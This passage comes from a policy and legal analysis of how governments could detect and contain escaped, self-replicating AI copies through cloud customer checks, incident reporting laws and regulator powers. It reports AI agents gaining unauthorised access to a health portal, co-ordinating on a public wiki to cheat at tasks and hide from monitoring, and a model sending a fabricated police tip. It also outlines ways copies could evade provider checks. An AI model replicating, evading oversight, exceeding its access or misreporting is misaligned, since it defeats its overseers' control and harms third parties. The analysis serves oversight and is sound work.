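| A training run on 10,000 chips | 10,000 | $480,000 | 87.6 million if it lasted all year |

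A hundred copies together would exceed the trigger, but they could spread their rentals across dozens of providers, so that none rented them more than a few servers. Lowering the trigger to eight chips would not solve the problem, because it would also cover university laboratories and small businesses, and a copy could still avoid it by compressing its weights to four bits and renting fewer chips.

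A customer's behaviour should therefore be the main trigger for checks on running copies. Warning signs include an order placed by software with no person logging in afterwards, a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes to the server as soon as the account opens, payment from a cryptocurrency wallet created that week, and a server that later starts ordering more servers. A provider can observe all of this without reading the customer's files.

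Each of these signs is common among honest customers, so a provider would have to combine them. Suppose 100,000 customers rent AI chips, ten of them are escaped copies, and a particular sign appears in 90% of copies and 5% of honest customers. If the provider investigated everyone with that sign, it would find nine copies and about 5,000 honest customers. If it investigated only customers with three such signs, and the signs occurred independently, it would find about seven copies and a dozen honest customers. In practice the signs would overlap, because a business that automates its orders may also pay in cryptocurrency, so there would be more false alarms. An official should ask providers to test the signs on their own records before the law specifies which signs to use.

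A provider should also share what it finds. If it closes an account, it can send the wallet address and other technical details to its competitors, which may be hosting copies from the same source. The 2024 proposal encouraged providers to form a consortium to exchange this information, using methods that protect customers' privacy.

### The law at the end of 2026

The 2024 proposal rested on two presidential orders, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). President Trump signed one in 2021, and President Biden signed the other, on AI, in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. The revocation removed the authority to require reports on AI training but apparently not the authority to require identity checks, which comes from the 2021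 order. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal or formally withdrawn it.

American policy has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. In January 2026 the department's export control office, BIS, agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers on certain conditions. One condition is that the buyers check their own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

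A broader rule followed on 19 November. It requires a licence when controlled chips go to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are based in the listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes the supplier knows a licence is necessary, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of the data centre's own customer checks.

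This rule would rarely catch an escaped copy, because a server with eight chips provides about 1% of the threshold and the rule covers which country a customer comes from, not what it is running. But the presumption of knowledge would be worth including in a replication law. Under an ordinary rule, a provider can be better off not asking awkward questions. If the law presumed that a provider knew what an unidentified customer was doing, the provider would have a reason to ask.

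The rule's legal basis is also doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A government drafting a new statute can avoid this dispute by giving its regulator express power over computing services. It should define those services broadly, since IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version of the American bill for covering too few of them.

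India already has a general identification duty. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent out virtual servers to record customers' validated names and addresses, ownership and reasons for hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years. The order has no minimum size, so it is better suited than the American rules to finding running copies, although its purpose is ordinary cybersecurity.

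According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help officials locate the machines but not the people who rent them. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on those who supply or use AI and does not require cloud providers to identify their customers.

### What banks' experience suggests

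Banks have checked their customers for decades under threat of heavy fines, with poor results as measured by the money recovered. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize far less than 1% of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation. A bank can get into serious trouble for failing to report a criminal but seldom for reporting an honest customer, so it has an incentive to report too much.

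These figures don't count the crimes that the checks deter. A copy is also in some ways easier to stop than a money launderer, because it has to stay on its server to keep running. A provider that finds a copy late can still stop it, whereas closing a launderer's account achieves little once the money has moved to another bank.

Cloud providers would need to act faster than banks, however. American banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it. If each copy of an AI started another every ten days, one copy would become eight in that time. A cloud rule should therefore let the provider freeze new orders at once and suspend the server after a short review, without waiting for the authorities.

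Compliance costs tend to weigh more heavily on small firms. In a study of eleven American banks, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks in 2018, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small cloud providers could face the same disadvantage. A government could reduce it by approving a shared verification service, so that small providers need not build their own.

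i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the American proposal offered no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect a provider from liability if it followed them. Without one, a cautious provider may refuse any customer who looks unusual. A safe harbour for the identity check seems reasonable, because the provider can complete that check and prove it. It would be riskier to offer one for monitoring, since a provider could follow a fixed list of warning signs long after copies had learned to avoid them.

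### Ways around the checks

An agent that breaks into an honest customer's account uses an identity the provider has already verified. The provider can still compare the account's behaviour with its past use, and ask the customer to approve, on a separate device, a sudden order for AI chips. The real customer will probably also object to a charge of $384 a day. A large company might not notice the charge for months, so providers should also send alerts when a new kind of server appears on an account.

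A copy, or a person helping it, could instead set up a front company. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard this is by posing as customers and writing to more than 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries. In nearly half the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A cloud provider should therefore verify the identity of a living person behind each company and treat the registration certificate as weak evidence. This will not stop a willing accomplice, but it will give the police someone to question.

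Small resellers are a harder problem, because they buy computing power in bulk and the original provider may see only the reseller's name. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers ensure that their foreign resellers carried out the same checks, and drop any that had not corrected known failures within 30 days. Thirty days is slow for copies that multiply every ten days. The provider should be able to suspend a single server immediately while it settles the rest with the reseller.

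Checks by cloud providers would not affect a person who runs a copy on their own hardware. Sellers of AI servers could also check their buyers, but Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions continuing claims of black-market chip sales despite years of American export controls. Customer checks also would not stop copies that hijack machines. They would mainly make replication harder by denying copies the most convenient source of powerful chips.

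The strongest objection to a broad rule is that it would reduce privacy. i2Coalition argues that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without collecting information from all of them, and that the proposal's definitions could cover blogging platforms. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to rent a server anonymously. Most websites do not need AI chips, so a government can address much of this objection by checking the identity only of customers who rent machines able to run a capable model. It could also leave the records with the provider and require officials to get a court order to see them, except in an emergency. Exempting ordinary servers will become harder to defend if dangerous models shrink enough to run on them.

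Customers may also move to countries with weaker rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that when the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, data centres in Southeast Asia imported the chips and rented out the computing power. After India's 2022 order, several VPN providers removed their servers from the country. A copy could move even more easily, since it has no staff or offices to relocate.

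A government can limit this by making access to its chips or its market conditional on equivalent checks abroad. The United States has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Few other states have that leverage, so the rest would have to agree on common rules, or at least arrange for their providers to exchange warnings.

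### Whether the duty to prevent requires customer checks

No court has considered whether due diligence requires a state to make cloud providers check their customers. The duty to monitor private operators in *Pulp Mills* offers an analogy, but those operators ran the dangerous activity themselves, whereas a cloud provider may not know it is hosting a copy. A claimant would do better to argue that customer checks are an obvious means of prevention for a government with a large cloud industry, that India already uses a version of them, and that banks have worked under similar duties for years.

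That argument supports some form of customer check but no particular trigger, because states have not agreed on one and the evidence about warning signs is limited. A government could reasonably begin with identity checks for anyone who rents AI chips, and add the behavioural trigger once providers had tested it.

The checks could also give a state the knowledge that the *Corfu Channel* rule requires, for example if a provider reported that a copy was attacking computers abroad. A state that refused to collect such reports would still be at risk, because a court might hold it responsible for what it should have known.

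## Requiring companies to report incidents

A cloud provider can detect only the AI copies that rent its machines. Earlier warning signs, such as an agent leaving its test environment or model weights appearing on the wrong server, usually occur inside the developer's own systems, so a government learns of them only if someone reports them.

The ICJ requires vigilance in enforcement, and a regulator cannot act on failures or warn other states about them unless it hears of them. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires a state to notify others without delay of an emergency likely to affect them. States accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents in a 1986 treaty, after the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster. Neither text covers AI. But if a court applied the duty of prevention to AI, a government that had never required companies to report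 incidents could hardly use its ignorance as an excuse.

The United States has no general federal rule requiring companies to report AI incidents. According to a September 2026 Reuters explainer published by CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, but that rule is meant to protect shareholders.

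### What should count as an incident

Most reporting laws require a report only after actual harm. That is too late for replication, because an escaped copy may do nothing harmful for weeks while it multiplies. Companies should therefore have to report an escape from containment even if nobody is hurt. Near misses are also worth reporting. If an agent finds a working password for a cloud account and a monitor stops it in time, the report shows where the next escape might begin. Alarming test results, such as a model copying itself in half its attempts, give the earliest warning.

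On 16 October 2026, the American agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published voluntary practices that define some of these events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes a "control incident" as an AI agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

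The document distinguishes a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but a control incident need not involve an attack on a computer system. An agent can also cause one by making an unauthorised payment.

The definition clearly covers an agent that copies its weights to a rented server on its own initiative. It excludes deliberate releases, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The document also treats an agent as instructed if an attacker hijacks it with hidden text on a web page. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. The author has a commercial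 interest, but the criticism is right for replication, since a copy is equally hard to recall whoever ordered it.

The word "significant" would also be too vague in a statute. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so a company could decide that almost any incident was too minor to report. A law should instead list the events that companies must always report.

### Four sets of rules compared

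The EU's Code of Practice and California's law already require companies to report incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Most of the American wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition of a "critical safety incident", and its *Section 1422* (2026) sets New York's reporting deadlines. Illinois closely follows both states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and the Daily Herald gives the state's two deadlines.

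| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, for signatories | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Triggers | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Closely follows California and New York |
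| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from identifying the incident |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency agency |
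| **Expressly covers unauthorised copying of weights without injury** | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| **Expressly covers loss of control without injury** | No | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Apparently only some cases of deception |

The EU's Code counts the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief or the model itself copies them. The American laws don't require companies to report copying unless it causes an injury or catastrophic harm, which includes more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A copy that rented a server and worked quietly would cause far less damage than that.

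California also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and merely encourages them for smaller ones. A developer that lost control of a smaller model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, would not have to report the incident.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it hadn't started because the company had discovered only odd network traffic. New York's 72 hours start once the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company doesn't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, highlight New York's shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

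### Two late disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to TechRadar, that was 84 days after it happened.

For all that time, the agency that runs the portal had no warning from OpenAI that it should close the gap or check what the agent had touched. The breach did not involve replication, but the same delay would be disastrous if it did. If an escaped copy and its descendants doubled every ten days, one copy would become

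$$2^{84/10} \approx 338$$

After three days there would still probably be only one.

The EU's Code arguably required OpenAI to report the incident. Unauthorised access to a government health portal looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Even if OpenAI learned this as late as 31 August, the report was due by 5 September. OpenAI could reply that the EU's rules concern risks within the EU and exclude some testing before release. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty under the Code to warn Australia.

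Illinois's law did not require a report, because it was not yet in force. Even if it had been, the breach probably would not have counted as an incident, assuming that nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive OpenAI. If it had counted, the 72-hour reporting period would have ended on 3 September at the latest.

The second case concerns DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. NDTV (2026) describes a Reuters investigation which found that OpenAI's agents began using the site as a message board in May. In more than 15,000 edits, the agents exchanged advice on cheating at tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding what they did. OpenAI knew for weeks and told nobody, although it was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face.

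During those weeks, anyone studying that attack lacked valuable evidence that agents had already used a public website to co-ordinate. With that evidence, other developers could have searched their own records for the same behaviour, and the owners of similar websites could have watched for it.

California's law was in force, and its rule on deception fits the case fairly well. The agents helped each other to evade OpenAI's monitoring, apparently outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that cheating at tasks is a long way from killing more than 50 people. A regulator could answer that agents which teach each other to hide make every other safeguard less reliable. The regulator's argument seems better, but the wording leaves a company room to disagree in good faith.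 If the regulator is right, the report was due 15 days after OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

New York's law was also not yet in force, so no report was due under it. From January 2027, the same facts would raise the same question about catastrophic risk, but the company would have to file any required report within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

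A reporting law also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents, because otherwise the companies that monitor least carefully would have the least to report. Shorter reporting deadlines would not solve slow detection. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that nobody noticed for 72 days.

### Who reports and who reads the report

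The developer usually knows the most about an incident, but it isn't always the first to know. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Cloud providers, outside evaluators and victims should therefore also have a way to report incidents. California lets any member of the public report them, though officials are only required to review reports from developers. A pending federal rule would also require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

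Companies should send all these reports to one authority that is staffed day and night, and notify the owner of any affected system at the same time. The October practices recommend notifying every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices also invite companies to share near misses with NIST and the NSA, but do not require it.

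Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to warn the country where the harm may occur, although that warning is the one most central to the duty to prevent. California's officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's may send one to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

California asks companies for the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. These details are enough to start an inquiry but not to find a missing copy. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a better template that would record the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how people contained it, the effects on others and the conditions for restarting. The template would also separate observed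 behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. Reports of replication should also include whether weights left the company, where they went, and which accounts and wallets the agent used, so that cloud providers can search for copies.

California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) adds that the version sent to Californian legislators may also omit what a company calls a trade secret. There are good reasons to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, because another attacker could use them. But the public will otherwise see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. An authority could keep the technical report confidential and publish a short account once the danger has passed, but trade secrecy should never delay a warning to a victim.

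An employee may be the only person willing to report an incident that the company would rather ignore. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their response to reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

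An engineer who notices a strange transfer but doesn't work on safety is protected only by the state's general whistleblower law. A replication law should protect everyone who works for the developer, including contractors. Illinois will also require confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### A reporting clause

An official could combine the best parts of these rules as follows.

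1. A developer, evaluator or cloud provider must telephone the authority within 24 hours of having reason to believe that weights have left authorised machines, or that an agent has reached an outside system without its operator's permission. A written report must follow within 72 hours. The duty applies whether or not anyone is hurt, and whoever gave the order.
2. It must report a near miss, or a model's first success in a complete replication test, within 15 days.
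3. It must tell the owner of any affected system when it tells the authority.
4. It must update the authority every week until it has accounted for every copy.
5. The authority must warn any state that may suffer harm as soon as it has credible information.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia in August or, at the very latest, on 1 September.

The authority also needs a plan for responding when a company reports an incident. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the damage from such incidents. At a minimum, the official on duty should be able to order a shutdown, have evidence preserved, and send a description of the copy to cloud providers and foreign counterparts. The company should not restart the system until it has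 shown that the same escape would now fail.

### An investigation body

Someone also has to find out why an incident happened. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent.

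The NTSB can compel evidence, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An equivalent body for AI would have similar powers over logs, models and staff. Arnold and Llerena would have it investigate only incidents that meet clear triggers, protect certain confidential information by statute, and give one agency priority so that companies do not face several investigations at once.

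The National Transportation Safety Board does not license or fine airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airlines. The same independence would be useful in AI, where a licensing authority may have approved the run that went wrong. The proposal's weakness is that investigations would begin only after an incident. A year-long investigation would improve the next set of rules but would be too slow to catch a copy that had already escaped.

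### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies that fear a penalty for not reporting may report everything, as banks do with suspicious payments. Industry has complained about the pending federal rule on cyber incidents, citing its scope, its cost and its overlap with other duties. The number of serious AI incidents so far looks manageable. TechRadar counts roughly 30 that four large developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author believes the true figure exceeds 80. Even 80 would be about 20 a month, which a small team could read. There would be far more near misses, so a regulator should accept them on a short standard form. Common templates would also help small developers, who Eurasia Review expects will find the cost of careful reporting hardest to bear.

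Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report could help a victim sue, so a company's lawyers may prefer a vague one. National Law Review already advises companies to consider putting their investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep the findings out of court. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by barring NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages. An AI law could likewise bar victims from using the incident report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available to them. A company that reported late should lose that protection.

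The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA. A similar waiver would suit near misses in which a developer's monitor caught an agent before it replicated, but it should not cover a company that ignored repeated warnings.

A government might prefer not to receive incident reports, because under the *Corfu Channel* rule it could be held responsible for failing to act on what it learned from them. But a government that deliberately avoided this information would look worse in court than one that received a report and responded imperfectly.

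No court has held that due diligence requires compulsory reporting of AI incidents. But for a state that hosts frontier developers, the case for requiring reports is stronger than the case for requiring licences. The EU and three American states have all adopted a reporting duty, it imposes little burden, and without one the state must rely on companies to volunteer information about the incidents it is supposed to prevent. A court would find it harder to insist on a particular deadline, since existing deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. It could more easily fault a rule that requires a report only after an injury, because by then a copy of the AI may have been running abroad for weeks.

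## Giving the regulator the means to enforce

A regulator that receives an incident report must be able to check it and act on it. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI companies were reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Since *Pulp Mills* requires vigilance in enforcement as well as suitable rules, a reporting law alone would not protect a government that lacks this information.

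### What an enforcer needs

Suppose a developer reports that an agent reached the internet during a test but that no model weights left the developer's premises. The regulator needs several powers to verify the claim about the weights.

1. **Documents and testimony.** It orders the company to preserve its logs and hand them over with the register of copies, and it interviews the engineers who ran the test.
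2. **Inspection on site.** Its inspectors visit the office and the data centre without notice and look for machines that the register omits.
3. **Access to the model.** Its evaluators run the same version, with the same safeguards switched off, to see whether the agent escapes again.
4. **Secure computing.** If the regulator takes a copy of the weights, it becomes another target for thieves. It should either test on the developer's machines with its own monitoring software or build a facility at least as secure as the developer's.
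5. **An emergency stop.** If the evidence is worrying, an official on duty halts the run or the service before the investigation ends.

The emergency power is the most intrusive, so the cost of using it wrongly matters. If a run uses 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, a halt of 72 hours costs

$$10{,}000 \times \$2 \times 72 = \$1.44\ \text{million}$$

Halting a public service for the same time could cost a company with a turnover of $20 billion about $160 million in revenue, and would also harm its customers. The law could therefore let one official halt a training run on reasonable suspicion, but require stronger evidence and a second signature to halt a service. A court should review either order within days, and an appeal should not suspend it. The order should also bind the data centre, which can cut the power if the developer refuses to comply.

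### Who can compel, and with what staff

The EU's AI Office has the widest powers over frontier models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* adds that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. The law firm CMS reports that the draft also provided for access to model weights and hosting infrastructure.

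On-site inspection is less developed. DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) describes how Italy lets its National Cybersecurity Agency inspect without notice under the AI Act. But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities mostly supervise other AI systems, so Italy's inspectors could check an insurer that uses a model more easily than the laboratory that trained it.

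The EU's power to stop a model also has limits. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company, which would take too long if copies were already spreading. The draft regulation allowed interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could halt a training run before release.

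| Body | Staff and money | What it can compel | What depends on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, of whom 35 to 40 supervise the most advanced models | Documents, access to models, corrective measures, fines | Little, once a model is on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £100 million of initial funding in 2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Nothing | All access to companies' unreleased models |
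| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | Nothing | All access to companies' unreleased models |
| California's attorney general | A large justice department, but no team of model evaluators under SB 53 | Documents and testimony by subpoena; penalties through the courts | Running tests on a model, unless a court orders access |

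AISI has the skill to examine a frontier model but no legal power to demand access to one. California's attorney general can demand records but would have to hire people to interpret them. CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has neither the legal power nor much money, since $10 million would rent those 10,000 chips for about three weeks. The US Commerce Department used its export-control power against Anthropic's Fable 5 after the model's release, but that power is separate from CAISI. None of the four bodies has a clear power to halt a training run.

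The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that oversees frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that put the number at about 40 in September. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the work will probably need more than 150 people, and that recruitment is slow because the EU's pay scales are rigid and AI companies pay far more. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

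By a rough calculation, a unit of 40 people might just keep up with testing. Suppose half of them only evaluate models, in teams of five, and each evaluation takes a month. The four teams would complete about 44 evaluations in an eleven-month working year. If ten companies each released four covered models a year, the unit could test all 40 models and have four months of one team's time left for all incidents, complaints and follow-up. One investigation on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would use up that time.

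Hiring more staff would cost little compared with the industry's revenue. If each of 160 specialists cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a single company that makes $20 billion a year in sales. A government could collect the money through a compulsory levy on developers, so that the regulator would not have to bargain for its budget with ministers who want to attract AI investment. A court would probably give little weight to a wealthy state's excuse that its regulator could not afford staff.

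### What authorities have enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so much of the first effort concerned copyright.

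On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

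On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

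Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised this pace, and three civil society groups have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their open letter, the groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU must be able to verify. A regulator also has other risks to police. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. A separate budget for replication would prevent work on it from competing with work on other risks for the same few experts.

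Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and questions are a normal first step, so a court would probably not blame the Commission for starting there. The Commission's approach would be much harder to defend if another agent escaped in mid-2027 while officials were still analysing the replies.

In the United States, investigators have had to use mainly general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels answers but does not mean the company broke the law. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened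 its safeguards.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official US enforcement action concerning rogue AI agents, and reports that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have also sought information from OpenAI. The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive practices. CNA explains that the agency could act against a company that concealed known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards. It has less power over a developer that admits its containment is poor.

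Florida's attorney general applied for a temporary injunction to prevent OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. So an official without the statutory power to order an emergency stop can at least ask a court for one. But the official must first assemble a case for a judge unfamiliar with the technology, and an escaped copy of an AI could reach another country before the hearing.

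### Whether the fines deter

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* reproduces the rule. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is

$$0.03 \times \$20\ \text{billion} = \$600\ \text{million}$$

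California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the same company earns in about 26 minutes. The attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach the European figure.

A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if the chance of punishment, $p$, multiplied by the fine, $F$, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, $G$:

$$p \times F > G$$

Suppose a rule requires the company to pause a training run for two weeks, at a cost of $6.7 million in idle chips. If the fine for breaking the rule is $600 million, a 1.2% chance of punishment is enough to make pausing cheaper than the expected fine. A single fine of $1 million, as in California, would cost the company less than pausing even if punishment were certain. California's penalty therefore works mainly through bad publicity, lawsuits and the risk that one failure produces many violations.

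The European fine is a weaker deterrent when the gain from breaking the rules is larger. If a two-week lead over a competitor is worth $200 million, the chance of punishment must exceed one in three for the fine to deter the company, and the Commission has not yet fined companies under these powers often enough for them to expect that. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of its current turnover. The €15 million figure sets the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it matters for start-ups with hardly any sales.

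The Commission's record under other laws makes the threat more credible. It fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under its rules for large digital platforms, and the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May. But a fine imposed after the harm can't bring back an escaped copy. A replication law should therefore add a daily penalty for disobeying an order to stop. At 0.1% of annual turnover a day, the company in the example would pay $20 million for each day it continued the run.

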